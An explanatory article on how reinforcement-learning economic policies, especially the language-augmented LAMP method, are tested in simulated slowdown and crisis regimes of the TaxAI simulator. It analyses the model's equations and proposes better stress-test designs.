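# Testing learned economic policies in simulated slowdowns and crises: how it is done and what the results show

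## Learned policies and the simulated economy they are tested in

Economists use computer models of an economy to study what would happen if a tax rose or a recession struck. Traditionally, the researcher specifies how households and governments decide, or works out their best decisions mathematically. Newer work uses machine learning instead. An algorithm controls the households, the government or both, tries out choices over many simulated years, and keeps those that score well. This training produces a learned policy, a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. "Policy" is a technical term here and covers a household's saving habits as well as a government's tax schedule. The computer model used for training is called the simulator.

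A policy that does well in the economy it trained in may do badly in another. Researchers can test this by changing some of the simulator's parameters to represent a slowdown or a crisis and running the policy again. In *Think, Speak, Decide*, Ma, Mi and colleagues (2025) did this with LAMP, a method that equips simulated households with a language model. They trained it in a stable setting of TaxAI, a simulator that Mi, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *TaxAI* (2023); the two papers share two authors. They reported that LAMP's households still earned the highest reward in a slowdown and a crisis. The significance of this result depends first on how the households learned and what the simulated economy contains.

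### How a household learns to save and work

Mi and colleagues illustrate TaxAI's accounts with a household that starts the year with wealth of 100, earns 100 from work and 4 in interest, and pays a fifth of that income in tax. This leaves it 183.2 to spend or save. It consumes 30, which costs about 32 with a 6.5% consumption tax, and saves the remaining 151 or so, about 83% of the 183.2. Each year the household decides what share of its resources to save and how many hours to work.

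Reinforcement learning finds good decisions by trial and error. After each year, the simulator gives the algorithm a reward and the situation at the start of the next year. The reward is the household's utility for the year, which consumption raises and work lowers. Saving lowers this year's reward and raises later ones, so the algorithm cannot judge a saving decision by one year's reward. It therefore tries to maximize the return, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines as the sum of present and future rewards, with each later year discounted by a constant factor. In TaxAI the factor is 0.975, so utility 27 years away counts about half as much as utility today.

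Training starts from a neural network whose choices are more or less arbitrary. The algorithm runs the simulated economy, records situations, choices and rewards, and adjusts the network. LAMP, like many methods, uses two networks for this. The critic estimates the return that will follow a given choice in a given situation. The actor is the policy itself, and training shifts it towards choices that the critic rates highly. Dynamic programming, the classical alternative in economics, requires the probability of every possible next situation in advance, while reinforcement learning needs only a simulator to sample from. Rawat stresses that reinforcement learning lacks the guarantees of dynamic programming. Its results depend on technical settings and the starting point, and training can settle on a poor policy without any sign of a problem. When researchers compare methods, a trained policy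 used for comparison may therefore score low simply because its training went badly.

Households also learn at the same time as one another. If all households save more, the firm has more capital and wages rise, so the best number of hours for one household to work depends on what the others do, and the others are still learning. Economists and computer scientists call this a Markov game, in which several agents choose separately in a shared environment and each agent's results depend on the others' choices. LAMP handles this with MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), in which the critic receives every agent's actions during training, but each agent acts only on its own observations afterwards.

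Suppose the household in the example has learned in training to save 83%, and then enters an economy where savings earn 8% instead of 4%, as they do in LAMP's slowdown. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of the test. The household may meet situations that hardly ever came up in training, where the network's output is little better than a guess. It may also meet a familiar situation in which the old answer is now wrong. Its 151 will earn 12 in interest next year instead of 6, so 83% may no longer be the right share to save. If nothing the household observes reveals the interest rate, the policy will still choose 83%. More training in the old economy would not fix this, because 83% was the right answer there.

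### The TaxAI economy

TaxAI is a version of the Bewley–Aiyagari model, which economists use to study saving and inequality among households that cannot insure against income risks. Each step is one year, and households neither age nor die. Mi, Yang and colleagues (2025), who include some of TaxAI's researchers, built a later platform, *EconGym*. They recommend such infinitely lived households for studying precautionary saving and responses to taxation. Their survey of existing platforms lists TaxAI as a simulator only for taxation questions, with room for 10,000 households. The better-known AI Economist has ten agents, who collect wood and stone.

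Households differ in their starting wealth and in their productivity, e. Ordinarily productivity follows

log e = 0.982 × log e(last year) + 0.2 × u,

where u is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. Good and bad luck therefore fade slowly: half of a shock is still there after about 38 years. There is also a "super-star" state, in which a household is 504.3 times as productive as the average. A household enters it with a probability of 2.2 in a million each year and, once there, stays with a probability of 99%. On these figures, 100 households that all start in the ordinary state would produce a super-star in roughly one 300-year run out of fifteen.

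A household's income is i = W·e·h + r·a, its wage income plus the interest on its wealth, where W is the wage rate, h the hours worked, r the interest rate and a the household's wealth. It cannot borrow, so a is never meant to fall below zero. Its budget for the year is

(1 + τs)·c + a′ = i − T(i) + a − Tᵃ(a),

with c for consumption, a′ for next year's wealth, τs for the consumption tax, and T and Tᵃ for the taxes on income and wealth. The household does not choose c and a′ directly. It chooses the share of the right-hand side that it saves, a number between 0 and 1, and consumption takes the rest. Mi and colleagues adopted this device because many learning algorithms cope badly with hard budget limits.

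Utility for the year is

c^(1−θ)/(1−θ) − h^(1+γ)/(1+γ).

TaxAI sets θ to 1, which leaves the first term undefined, so economists conventionally replace it with ln c. With γ = 2, the formula becomes ln c − h³/3. A 10% increase in consumption then adds about 0.095 to utility for rich and poor households alike, and each extra hour of work reduces utility by more than the hour before.

A single firm stands for all businesses. It produces Y = K^α L^(1−α), where K is capital and L is the sum of everyone's hours weighted by productivity. The firm pays for labour and capital what the last unit of each adds to output:

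W = (1−α)(K/L)^α and R = α(K/L)^(α−1).

With α at one third, labour always receives two thirds of output. More capital per unit of labour means higher wages and a lower rental rate R on capital. The production function has no separate term for technology or for weak demand.

A financial intermediary takes in households' savings and uses them to buy government bonds and capital, which it rents to the firm. It makes no profit, so the rent it earns on a unit of capital must equal the interest it owes savers plus depreciation, or R = r + δ. At TaxAI's standard values, R is 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10.

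The government is also a learning agent. Each year it sets five numbers: the level and progressivity of the income tax, the level and progressivity of the wealth tax, and public spending as a share of output. The income tax takes the form T(i) = i − (1−τ)·i^(1−ξ)/(1−ξ), which reduces to a flat tax at rate τ when ξ is zero. Any gap between spending and revenue goes into government debt, which carries interest at rate r. In TaxAI, the government can pursue growth, equality, welfare or a mixture of these, and in LAMP's main description it aims for GDP growth. The consumption tax is a fixed parameter, like the depreciation rate, so the government cannot adjust it in response to events.

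| Parameter | Standard value | Role |
|---|---|---|
| α | 1/3 | capital's share of output |
| β | 0.975 | discount factor for next year's utility |
| δ | 0.06 | share of capital that wears out in a year |
| r | 0.04 | interest rate on savings |
| τs | 0.065 | consumption tax |
| θ | 1 | aversion to risk in consumption |
| γ | 2 | steepness of the cost of work |

A run lasts 300 years at most. It ends early if the Gini coefficient of income or wealth, a measure of inequality between 0 and 1, passes a threshold (Mi and colleagues do not give its value), if household consumption and government spending together exceed output, if a household's wealth drops below zero, or if the reward calculation breaks down numerically. Researchers treat an early end as the collapse of the economy, but the rules match a real collapse only loosely. A real country can consume more than it produces for a year,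 by importing or by letting its capital run down, but in TaxAI this ends the run. The rule about negative wealth should rarely apply, since a household that saves a positive share of positive resources always has something left. No rule ends a run because output has declined for a long time.

The simulated economy can also collapse without a crisis. In TaxAI's own benchmark, with 100 households and a government that maximised welfare, runs lasted one year on average when there were no taxes and households acted at random. They lasted 204 years under the learning method MADDPG and the full 300 under two others.

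Ma and colleagues describe TaxAI as calibrated with real-world data, but this refers to the economy's starting point and does not mean that its movements have been matched to history. The data come from the 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, in which the US Federal Reserve asks American households about their assets, debts and income. Mi and colleagues use the survey to set households' initial wealth, and use its ratio of wealth to income, 6.6, to set the total amount of labour and the maximum working hours. The parameters in the table are fixed in advance. Households learn in training how to respond to a wage cut or a tax rise, and the calibration uses no data on what people did in past recessions.

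### LAMP and the methods it competes with

LAMP stands for Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Policy. A trained actor still makes each household's decisions, and the new part is an extra input that comes from text. Ma and colleagues call LAMP's three stages Think, Speak and Decide.

In the Think stage, a language model writes economic news for all households. Long-term news appears at fixed intervals, and short-term news appears when wealth inequality, social welfare or output per head changes by more than a threshold of 0.4. The published formula applies this threshold to all three measures, although a Gini coefficient cannot exceed 1 and output per head in TaxAI's benchmarks runs into the millions. How often short-term news appears therefore depends on a scaling that the formula does not show. The model then writes a private assessment for each household and rates its economic situation as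 bad, neutral or good. In one published example, it gives a rating of good after news that the wealth of the bottom half had risen by 259%. LAMP keeps an experience pool of reasoning that preceded high rewards. At each long-term checkpoint, it retrieves the reasoning that best matches the household's present state and adds it to the prompt.

Speak happens at the same checkpoints. The model drafts three public statements for each household, and a small scoring network picks one to broadcast. The model then guesses, on each household's behalf, how wealthy the other speakers are, scores the trustworthiness of their statements from 0 to 10, and adds a short reflection.

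In the Decide stage, a text encoder converts the reasoning and reflection into a long list of numbers. A small trained layer compresses the list to five numbers, which the actor receives along with its ordinary observations. Training adjusts the actor, the critic and the compressing layer, while the encoder stays fixed. The actor, not the language model, sets savings and hours. In a stress test, the language model may well describe a crisis correctly, because it was trained on a great deal of writing about crises. But the actor learned to use the five numbers in a stable economy, so a correct description helps only if the actor responds sensibly to values it has seldom or never received.

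Ma and colleagues compare LAMP with seven baselines, three without language and four with it:

- Random: households choose savings and hours at random.
- Rule-based: households follow a fixed economic rule that draws on a model of utility and production.
- MADDPG: a trained policy receives the numerical observations and no text.
- LLM-only: the language model names each household's action directly.
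- Chain of thought (CoT): the model writes out intermediate steps before it names the action.
- ReAct: the model alternates between written reasoning and action.
- Reflexion: the model writes criticism of its earlier attempts and uses it in later ones.

All four language baselines use the same model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. MADDPG is the most informative comparison because LAMP contains MADDPG and adds text to it. MADDPG is also the only baseline whose decision rule was clearly learned through reinforcement learning in the stable economy, so distribution shift poses the same problem for it as for LAMP. Random choice involves no learning, so a crisis cannot make its decision rule outdated.

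Ma and colleagues describe the amount of training inconsistently. They write in the main text that all methods had identical training budgets, but in the appendix they report 200 epochs (rounds of training) for MADDPG and 80 for every other method. Their stated reason is that methods without a language model take longer to settle. If the appendix is right, the difference favours MADDPG. It is also unclear what 80 epochs of training change in a baseline that only prompts a language model.

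### The test

The policies are trained in the stable regime, which uses TaxAI's standard values, and then tested in that regime, a slowdown and a crisis. The slowdown and the crisis change depreciation, the consumption tax and the interest rate, and the crisis also changes the weight on inequality in the government's objective. Each regime holds for a whole run, so households in the crisis regime start in the crisis rather than entering it from stable conditions. Ma and colleagues repeat the runs with eight seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random draws, and let each run last up to 300 years.

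Households observe none of the changed parameters. In TaxAI, each household observes nine numbers: the wage; the average wealth, income and productivity of the richest 10% and of the poorest 50%; and its own wealth and productivity. The government observes the first seven. The interest rate, the depreciation rate and the consumption tax are not included. A household can detect a new regime only through its effects, such as unusual changes in wages or other people's wealth.

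Text could give LAMP an advantage here, because the news-writing model receives two successive years of the public figures and can describe how they changed. A policy that receives only this year's nine numbers has no record of last year's. But the news-writing model has no access to the hidden parameters either, so it also has to infer a crisis from the public figures.

The group averages may also reveal the wealth of an individual household. The prompts that Ma and colleagues publish describe to the language model one rich household, four in the middle and five poor ones, which implies an economy of ten households. In an economy of that size, the average wealth of the richest 10% is the wealth of one household.

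In their main text, Ma and colleagues let every household observe the public economic figures, but in the appendix only the critic receives them, and households act on their own state plus the five numbers derived from the text. Under the appendix's description, text is a household's only source of information about the wider economy. If the plain MADDPG baseline had the same restriction, part of LAMP's advantage over it would come from access to the news, regardless of how good LAMP's reasoning is.

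The most important gap in the protocol is that Ma and colleagues do not state whether the actor's weights stay fixed during the slowdown and the crisis, or whether new entries are still added to the experience pool. Their pseudocode has a single loop that updates the networks and adds to the pool after each episode, with no separate procedure for testing. If both the actor and the pool are fixed, the test measures how well habits learned in a stable economy carry over to a bad one, and the pool supplies advice that earned high rewards in good times. If the actor is fixed but the pool still grows, households can gather experience of the crisis as they go, and 300 years is ample time for that. If the actor is updated too, the households are training in the crisis, and the test is no longer out of distribution in any useful sense.

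The pool is important, since removing it halved the length of runs even in the stable regime. Finding out which of these experiments took place would require checking the code that accompanies the paper or asking the researchers.

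## How the slowdown and crisis regimes work inside the model

Ma and colleagues use these values for the three parameters that set the slowdown and the crisis apart from the stable regime:

| Parameter | Stable | Slowdown | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation, δ | 6% | 12% | 10% |
| Consumption tax, τs | 6.5% | 2% | 10% |
| Interest rate, r | 4% | 8% | 10% |

Ma and colleagues give a reason for each change. In the slowdown, doubled depreciation represents a slump in productivity or equipment that becomes obsolete faster. The lower consumption tax is a fiscal stimulus against weak demand, and the higher interest rate reflects tighter credit or a central bank fighting inflation. In the crisis, the higher consumption tax represents both emergency tax increases and high prices that discourage spending. The 10% interest rate represents very tight monetary conditions. Ma and colleagues acknowledge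 that depreciation rises less than in the slowdown, but they still regard 10% depreciation as a significant supply shock.

These reasons involve weak demand, inflation and a central bank, none of which exist in TaxAI. Any effect on the simulated households must come from the model's equations. The calculations below, which Ma and colleagues do not report, apply the published settings to those equations.

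### Capital and wages

The firm rents capital at a rate equal to the interest rate plus depreciation, R = r + δ. This rate is 0.10 in the stable regime and doubles to 0.20 in both the slowdown (0.08 + 0.12) and the crisis (0.10 + 0.10).

Solving the firm's equation for the rental rate, R = α(K/L)^(α−1), for capital per unit of labour gives

K/L = (α/R)^(1/(1−α)).

With α at one third, the exponent is 1.5, so capital per unit of labour is 3.33^1.5, or about 6.09, in the stable regime and 1.67^1.5, or about 2.15, in the other two. The wage, (1−α)(K/L)^α, falls 29%, from about 1.22 to 0.86, because R doubles and the wage is proportional to 1/√R at this value of α.

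| Per unit of labour | Stable | Slowdown | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6.09 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| Wage | 1.22 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Output | 1.83 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Output needed to replace worn-out capital | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Output left to consume | 1.46 | 1.03 | 1.08 |

Higher depreciation alone would cut wages by 21% in the slowdown and 15% in the crisis. The higher interest rate alone would cut them by 15% in the slowdown and 21% in the crisis, so a household that observes only the wage cannot tell the two regimes apart.

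TaxAI has no separate productivity term, so Ma and colleagues have to represent a productivity slump through depreciation. In the later platform EconGym, Mi and colleagues multiply output by a productivity term that changes at random from year to year. If such a term fell permanently by about 21% and the rental rate stayed the same, wages would also fall by 29%.

### Whether capital really adjusts

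The 29% fall depends on capital adjusting until R = r + δ holds. In the textbook version of the model, the interest rate moves until households want to save exactly as much as the firm and the government want to borrow. Mi and colleagues instead list the interest rate among TaxAI's fixed parameters, so either another variable has to adjust or one of the textbook conditions has to fail.

Suppose the government has no debt and households' savings are 6.09 per unit of labour, equal to the capital the firm demands in the stable regime. In the slowdown or the crisis, the firm demands only 2.15, so the remaining 3.93 would have to go into government bonds. That would put government debt at about three years of output. Nothing in the model makes the government borrow that much. Unless it does, or households run down their savings, the condition cannot hold at the published interest rate.

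The intermediary may absorb the difference. With capital still at 6.09, the firm pays rent of 0.10 per unit, while interest and wear cost the intermediary 0.20. Its first-year loss equals a tenth of the capital stock in both the slowdown and the crisis. According to its published budget equation, it then has that much less capital to rent out the following year. If savings stayed the same, wages would fall by about 3.5% that year and keep falling. The shortfall also accrues interest, so capital could eventually drop below 2.15.

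Alternatively, the code may recalculate the interest rate each year as R − δ. With capital unchanged, this would give −2% in the slowdown and 0% in the crisis. Wages would stay steady at first, while savers would lose their interest income. Ma and colleagues expect households in the slowdown to save less "since returns are lower", which fits this possibility but contradicts their setting of 8%.

The code for both TaxAI and LAMP is public, and the lines that update capital and the interest rate would show which of these mechanisms operated in the tests. Until someone checks them, the 29% is best read as the long-run effect the equations imply, and the path to it is uncertain.

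### Higher interest helps savers and costs the government

If the interest rate stays at its published value, the shifted regimes hurt some households and enrich others. Households in TaxAI cannot borrow, so a higher interest rate never reduces their income directly. In a real credit squeeze, families with mortgages or other debts pay more.

The household from the earlier example, with wealth of 100 and wages of 100, has a pre-tax income of 104 in the stable regime. If its wages fall by 29% and its wealth and hours stay the same, its income drops to about 79 in the slowdown and 81 in the crisis. TaxAI also describes a rich household in its appendix, with wealth of 1,000 and wages of 50. Under the same assumptions, its income would rise from 90 to about 115 in the slowdown and 135 in the crisis, a 50% gain in the regime meant to represent the worst conditions.

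Households gain income if their wealth is more than about 7.3 times their annual wages in the slowdown, or 4.9 times in the crisis, at least until their wealth or their taxes change. Households with less wealth lose income. Mi and colleagues take a wealth-to-income ratio of 6.6 from the US survey. At an interest rate of 4%, that is about nine times wages, so a household with that ratio would gain in both regimes. But wealth is so unequal that most households hold much less than the average. As poor households lose income and rich ones gain it, inequality rises, and a run ends if the Gini coefficient passes its threshold.

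The government is the only borrower in the model that clearly loses. Its budget is (1 + r)B + G = B′ + T, where B is this year's debt, B′ next year's, G spending and T tax revenue. If debt equals one year's output, interest costs 4% of output in the stable regime, 8% in the slowdown and 10% in the crisis. If the government borrowed to cover all of this interest and otherwise balanced its budget, its debt would double in about 18, 9 and 7 years respectively. The slowdown also cuts the consumption tax from 6.5% to 2%, which reduces the revenue from any given amount of consumption by more than two thirds.

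The government is badly placed to respond because the seven numbers it observes include neither its debt nor the interest rate. A TaxAI government that learned its tax rule at 4% interest may therefore let debt build up. No rule ends a run when debt gets too high, so households may never pay for the interest that the government owes them. In EconGym, Mi and colleagues added public debt to what governments observe.

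### What the tax changes are worth

The consumption tax has a much smaller effect. A household that spends 100, tax included, consumes 93.9 in the stable regime, 98.0 in the slowdown and 90.9 in the crisis. With log utility, the tax cut in the slowdown raises utility by ln(1.065/1.02), or about 0.04, each year, and the tax rise in the crisis lowers it by about 0.03. LAMP's average reward is a little above 8 in all three regimes, so these changes are about half a percent of it. If consumption fell by 29% along with wages, utility would fall by 0.35, about eight times what the tax cut adds.

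These figures assume that LAMP kept TaxAI's log utility, which Ma and colleagues do not state outright. They print the general utility formula without a value for risk aversion, but they build on TaxAI, where the value is 1, and describe the stable regime's parameters as standard. Their results also rule out any higher value. With risk aversion above 1, the consumption term is negative at every level of consumption and work reduces utility further, so no household could earn the positive rewards they report. A lower value is possible and would make the tax changes more important. With risk aversion of 0.5, the slowdown's tax cut would be worth at least 0.17 at a reward of 8.

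### How households ought to respond

Ma and colleagues expect households in the slowdown to save less and work a little more to maintain their income. With log utility and the published interest rates, the equations do not support either prediction.

A household that spends its wages as it earns them works the same hours whatever the wage and the consumption tax. One more hour of work lowers its utility by h². The hour pays W·e, which buys W·e/(1+τs) of consumption, and with log utility this is worth W·e/((1+τs)·c). Since the household spends exactly what it earns, (1+τs)·c equals W·e·h, and the benefit of the extra hour simplifies to 1/h. The household therefore chooses hours so that h² = 1/h, which gives h = 1 in the model's units. A lower wage reduces the reward for an extra hour, but it also makes the household poorer and each purchase more valuable, and with log utility the two effects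 cancel out. A household whose interest income rises, however, has a reason to work less.

A higher interest rate is not a reason to save less. A household that lives entirely on its wealth should save 97.5% of its resources each year, which equals the discount factor, at any interest rate. If it also expects wages, a higher interest rate makes those future wages worth less today, so it should spend less in anticipation of them and save more.

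A policy's reward can fall in a slowdown or crisis because the economy is poorer, even if the policy has adapted well. The household that lives on its wages does best by working the same hours in every regime, yet after the tax changes it still loses about 0.30 of utility a year in the slowdown and 0.38 in the crisis. LAMP's average reward fell by similar amounts, 0.31 and 0.34. The match may be a coincidence, since LAMP's households also own wealth and the fall in wages is uncertain, but a poorer economy could account for the whole drop. To measure how badly a policy has adapted, researchers would need to compare it with one trained in the slowdown or the crisis itself.

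### Is the crisis worse than the slowdown?

The slowdown and the crisis are both coupled shocks, because each changes three parameters at once, but Ma and colleagues call the slowdown a "moderate shift" and the crisis a "large, coupled shift". Both double the rental rate and, in the long run, reduce wages by 29%, which is not a moderate fall.

The slowdown is harsher than the crisis on some measures. Its depreciation rate is higher, so the economy has to devote more of its output to replacing worn-out capital. In the crisis, about 4% more output per unit of labour is left to consume, and savers earn 10% instead of 8%. But the consumption tax is also higher in the crisis, and government debt costs more.

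Whether the crisis or the slowdown is worse for a household depends on its wealth. A household with no wealth consumes about 7% less in the crisis than in the slowdown because of the tax. Extra interest makes up for this once the household's wealth exceeds roughly four times its annual wages in the stable regime, assuming that it spends all its income and ignoring income and wealth taxes. The measured rewards also do not support the intended order, in which the crisis is worse. Six of the eight methods scored higher in the crisis than in the slowdown, and the other two, LAMP and the rule-based method, scored only 0.03 lower.

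The slowdown is therefore not a halfway point between normal times and a crisis. A method that does equally well in the slowdown and the crisis has not been shown to withstand increasingly severe shocks. The slowdown also combines a shock with a stimulus, so its results reflect both the damage from costlier capital and the relief from a lower tax. Separating the two effects would require more runs that change one parameter at a time.

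### A downturn without a beginning or an end

In the slowdown, a stock of machines loses half its value in five to six years, compared with eleven in the stable regime, and the parameters stay changed for the whole run. Households go through a period of adjustment because their starting wealth is based on the US survey and does not depend on the regime. But the first ten years make up only about 3% of a full run, so the average reward mostly reflects life in a permanently poorer economy.

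In a real recession, households have to notice that conditions have changed, draw on their savings for a few years and rebuild them afterwards. LAMP's test would not reward a policy for handling temporary losses well, and a policy that overreacts in the first year of a recession, or fails to adjust to the recovery, could still do well on average.

*Learning Macroeconomic Policies through Dynamic Stackelberg Mean-Field Games* (Mi, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used TaxAI to simulate a sudden crisis by taking half of every household's wealth in year 100 of a run. It compared its own method, in which the government learns what taxes to set while anticipating how households will respond, with US federal taxes and a tax formula from economic theory. Recovery was fastest under the paper's method, with average income and consumption returning to their earlier levels within about 5 years and average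 wealth within about 15. The paper left out two other policies because the economy collapsed under them long before year 100. This crisis destroys wealth without changing the rules of the economy, so there is a normal state to return to, whereas recovery is impossible in LAMP's regimes because the rules themselves have changed.

Much of what makes a real crisis painful is also absent from TaxAI:

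- **Unemployment.** The firm uses every hour that households offer, so a downturn lowers wages but nobody loses a job.
- **Household debt.** Nobody can default, lose a home or cut spending to pay off a loan.
- **Bank failure.** The intermediary follows fixed rules, and no rule covers a bank run or a bank's collapse.
- **Falling asset prices.** Households can only hold safe savings, so no stock market or housing crash can wipe out their wealth.
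- **Inflation.** The price of output is always 1.
- **Business failures and trade.** A single firm represents all businesses, and the economy has no foreign partners.

Some of these gaps matter when comparing methods. LAMP's language model was trained on text about layoffs and bank runs, and advice such as building up savings before a possible job loss would be useful in a real recession. Households in TaxAI cannot lose their jobs, so they don't need to save for that. EconGym fills several of the gaps by adding commercial banks that set their own deposit and lending rates, a central bank, a price level and risky investments, but Mi and colleagues list insurance and international trade among the features it still lacks.

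### Why use such a simple test?

The main advantage of defining the regimes with nine published numbers is that other research groups can enter them in TaxAI without collecting data or writing a new model. The runs are also fast. Mi and colleagues measured about six complete runs a second with ten households on a single processor thread. At that speed, the simulator would take about half a minute to complete the 192 runs needed for eight methods, three regimes and eight seeds. The language model would add far more time, but it is part of the methods being tested, not the design of the shocks.

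Every method also faces the same shocks from the same starting conditions, so if LAMP earns more than another method in the crisis regime, an easier crisis cannot be the reason. Comparing methods within that regime shows which policy performs better in an economy with costlier capital, lower wages and higher interest. The comparison is valid even if "crisis" is a poor name for the regime or the regime is no harsher than the slowdown.

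Simplicity also makes the results easier to check. With three changed parameters and a handful of equations, a reader can work out the expected fall in wages by hand and compare it with the simulation. A richer model with banks, layoffs and inflation would look more like a recession, but it would make it much harder to tell whether a method failed because of its policy or because of how the researchers modelled the banks. If Ma and colleagues published the paths of wages, capital and interest for each regime, readers could check more of the results, including whether the 29% fall in wages took place.

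## Other ways to choose the shocks

LAMP's crisis regime raises depreciation, the interest rate and the consumption tax together, so its results cannot show how much each change contributes. Statisticians separate such effects with a factorial design, which here would test every combination of the stable and crisis values. Three parameters with two values each give eight combinations, including the stable regime and the full crisis.

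### Eight settings for one crisis

The last column of the table gives the long-run change in yearly utility for a household that spends its wages as it earns them. These are calculations from TaxAI's equations with log utility. Ma and colleagues tested only the cases in the first and last rows.

| Depreciation | Interest rate | Consumption tax | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4% | 6.5% | 0 |
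| 10% | 4% | 6.5% | −0.168 |
| 6% | 10% | 6.5% | −0.235 |
| 6% | 4% | 10% | −0.032 |
| 10% | 10% | 6.5% | −0.347 |
| 10% | 4% | 10% | −0.201 |
| 6% | 10% | 10% | −0.267 |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | −0.379 |

The household loses 0.168 when only depreciation rises and 0.235 when only the interest rate rises, a sum of 0.403. When both rise, it loses 0.347, which is about 0.06 less than the sum. This difference is called the interaction. It arises because both parameters raise the firm's rental rate, and wages depend on the proportional rise in that rate. Four points of extra depreciation raise a rental rate of 0.10 by 40%, but a rate of 0.16 by only 25%. The tax does not interact with either parameter, since the loss it causes is the same in every combination.

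If a researcher switched the changes on one after another, the results would depend on the order. Depreciation would seem to cause a loss of 0.168 if it came first and 0.112 if it came after the interest rate. With all eight settings, the researcher can see both figures and explain the difference.

The same subtraction works for one method's lead over another. If LAMP's lead over MADDPG stayed the same when depreciation or the interest rate rose alone, but grew when both rose, the extra lead would come from the interaction between the two changes. The run with only a higher interest rate would also help show whether the code recalculates the interest rate each year, a possibility raised in the previous section. If it does, that run should look almost the same as the stable regime.

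Interactions are harder to measure than single scores because they combine several averages, each with random error. With equally noisy, independent runs, the standard error of a two-parameter interaction is twice that of one regime's average. Using the same seeds in every regime reduces this error because some of the random variation cancels out. Eight settings, eight methods and eight seeds make 512 runs, or about a minute and a half of simulator time at the speed Mi and colleagues measured. The crisis regime also changes the government's weight on inequality, so a complete factorial would need sixteen settings.

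When agents use a language model, the shock can be news added to their prompts. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy in *EconAI* in which a language model decides how much households work and spend. From March 2020 in the simulation, they added the US declaration of a COVID-19 national emergency to every agent's prompt and changed no other parameters. Unemployment jumped, fell only partway back, and stayed higher through 2021 than in a run without the news.

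The experiment shows that text alone can change a simulated economy. It is weaker evidence of how people respond to a crisis, because OpenAI trained the model, GPT-4o-mini, on text that includes accounts of the pandemic. The model may have reproduced the events of 2020 from those accounts. The published equations also make pessimistic households more willing to work, which should reduce unemployment, so the jump must have come from another part of the system.

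Researchers could test LAMP by combining stable or crisis parameters with routine or alarming news. Alarming news in a stable economy would show whether households overreact to a false alarm, and routine news in a crisis would show how much LAMP's performance depends on accurate reporting.

### Raising the severity in steps

A factorial design uses only a low and a high value for each parameter, so it cannot show where between them a policy starts to fail. A graded test moves the parameters in steps from their stable values to their crisis values. Halfway, depreciation is 8%, the interest rate is 7% and the consumption tax is 8.25%. Long-run wages are 18% below their stable level at that point, 29% below it in the full crisis and 42% below it if all three changes are doubled. These settings have a clear order of severity, unlike LAMP's slowdown and crisis.

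Such a scale can separate two policies with the same score in the crisis, since one may get slightly worse with every step while the other barely declines until near the end and then collapses. A full grid would also show which combinations of parameters cause the collapse, but the number of runs grows quickly. Five values for each of three parameters give 125 settings, or 1,000 runs per method with eight seeds.

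*Adaptive Insurance Reserving via CVaR-Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Macroeconomic Regimes* (Dong, 2025) tests a policy that decides how much money an insurer sets aside for claims. In each period, the policy can raise or lower these reserves by up to 10%. A single number represents economic pressure on claims, and it averages 1.0 in a calm regime, 1.2 in a moderate one, 1.5 in a volatile one and 1.8 in a recession. Dong trained the policy on all four regimes in that order, then tested it with the number fixed at 0.8, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 for a whole run.

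From the mildest shock to the most severe, the share of periods with reserves below the regulatory minimum rose from 1% to 4% for workers' compensation insurance and from 2% to 5% for other liability insurance. Performance worsened only slightly, but the policy's training had included shocks similar to most of those in the test. Shocks of 1.0 and 1.5 are the averages of two training regimes. Even 2.0 is half a standard deviation above the recession average, so about 31% of the shocks in recession training would have been larger. Unlike LAMP's households, the policy also observes the shock and the number of the regime. Dong gives no fixed-shock figures for the traditional reserving methods, so the learned policy's lead over them at each level can't be calculated.

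In another test, closer to LAMP's, Dong trained the policy only in the calm and moderate regimes and then tested it in the recession, whose average shock is three standard deviations above the moderate regime's. Dong reports that the policy's risk stayed "bounded" while violations rose sharply under the traditional methods, but gives no figures for either.

### Shocks that arrive and fade

To represent a recession that passes, researchers could leave the economy stable until year 100, change the parameters to their crisis values, and shrink the change by 30% each year. Depreciation from year 100 would then be

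δ(t) = 0.06 + 0.04 × 0.7^(t−100),

so that half of the shock is gone after about two years. Such a test would show how far consumption falls, how long it takes to recover, and whether households start rebuilding their savings too late.

A temporary shock barely changes the usual average reward. If a household loses 0.38 of utility in the first year and the loss also shrinks by 30% a year, the total loss is about 1.26, which lowers the average over 300 years by 0.004. The average loss over the ten years after the shock is about 0.12, which is much easier to distinguish from noise. A test with temporary shocks therefore needs a score for the years around the shock.

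The best response can also depend on whether a shock will fade. Nuño, Renner and Scheidegger (2025), in *Monetary Policy with Supply Regimes*, modelled an economy that switches at random between normal times and bad times, when production costs are higher. After a temporary rise in costs, a central bank that can commit to a plan does best to let prices rise and then bring them back to their old level. After a switch to bad times, it should let prices settle at a higher level. When the researchers replaced the switches with a shock that fades very slowly and has the same mean and variance, the model no longer produced two distinct levels of real interest rates.

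Households in this model also know that bad times may come. Normal times last 12 years on average, and bad times last six. During normal times, households try to save more as a precaution, but the supply of bonds is fixed, so their extra demand only pushes down the interest rate. The natural rate, the real interest rate there would be if prices adjusted freely, is 0% in normal times and 2.7% in bad times.

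LAMP's households trained in an economy that never left its stable regime. They had reason to save against a fall in their own productivity, but not against a crisis that hits everyone. If the economy occasionally left the stable regime during training, households could learn to build up savings beforehand. A similar crisis would then no longer be new to them, so researchers would have to test them in longer or deeper downturns than those in training.

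### Which changes belong together?

Someone still has to decide which parameters change together, and by how much. *A Typology of Economic Shocks and Applications for Macroeconomic Analysis* (Zhang, Giambertoni and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, sorts 20 types of shock into five categories: demand, supply, environmental, financial and policy-induced. It treats recessions as combinations of shocks. The Great Recession of 2007–2009 combined a banking crisis with tighter credit, falling asset prices and a loss of consumer confidence. US output fell to about 94% of its earlier level and took more than four years to recover. In the COVID-19 recession, shipping bottlenecks and import shortages coincided with weaker exports and lower consumer confidence. Output fell faster than in the Great Recession but recovered within a year.

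In the last two US recessions, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, loosened monetary policy, and in 2020 the government also provided large-scale support. LAMP's crisis regime instead raises both interest rates and taxes, which can happen when, for example, a government loses access to credit. It also reduces output per unit of labour by 29% in the long run, whereas total output fell by about 6% in the Great Recession.

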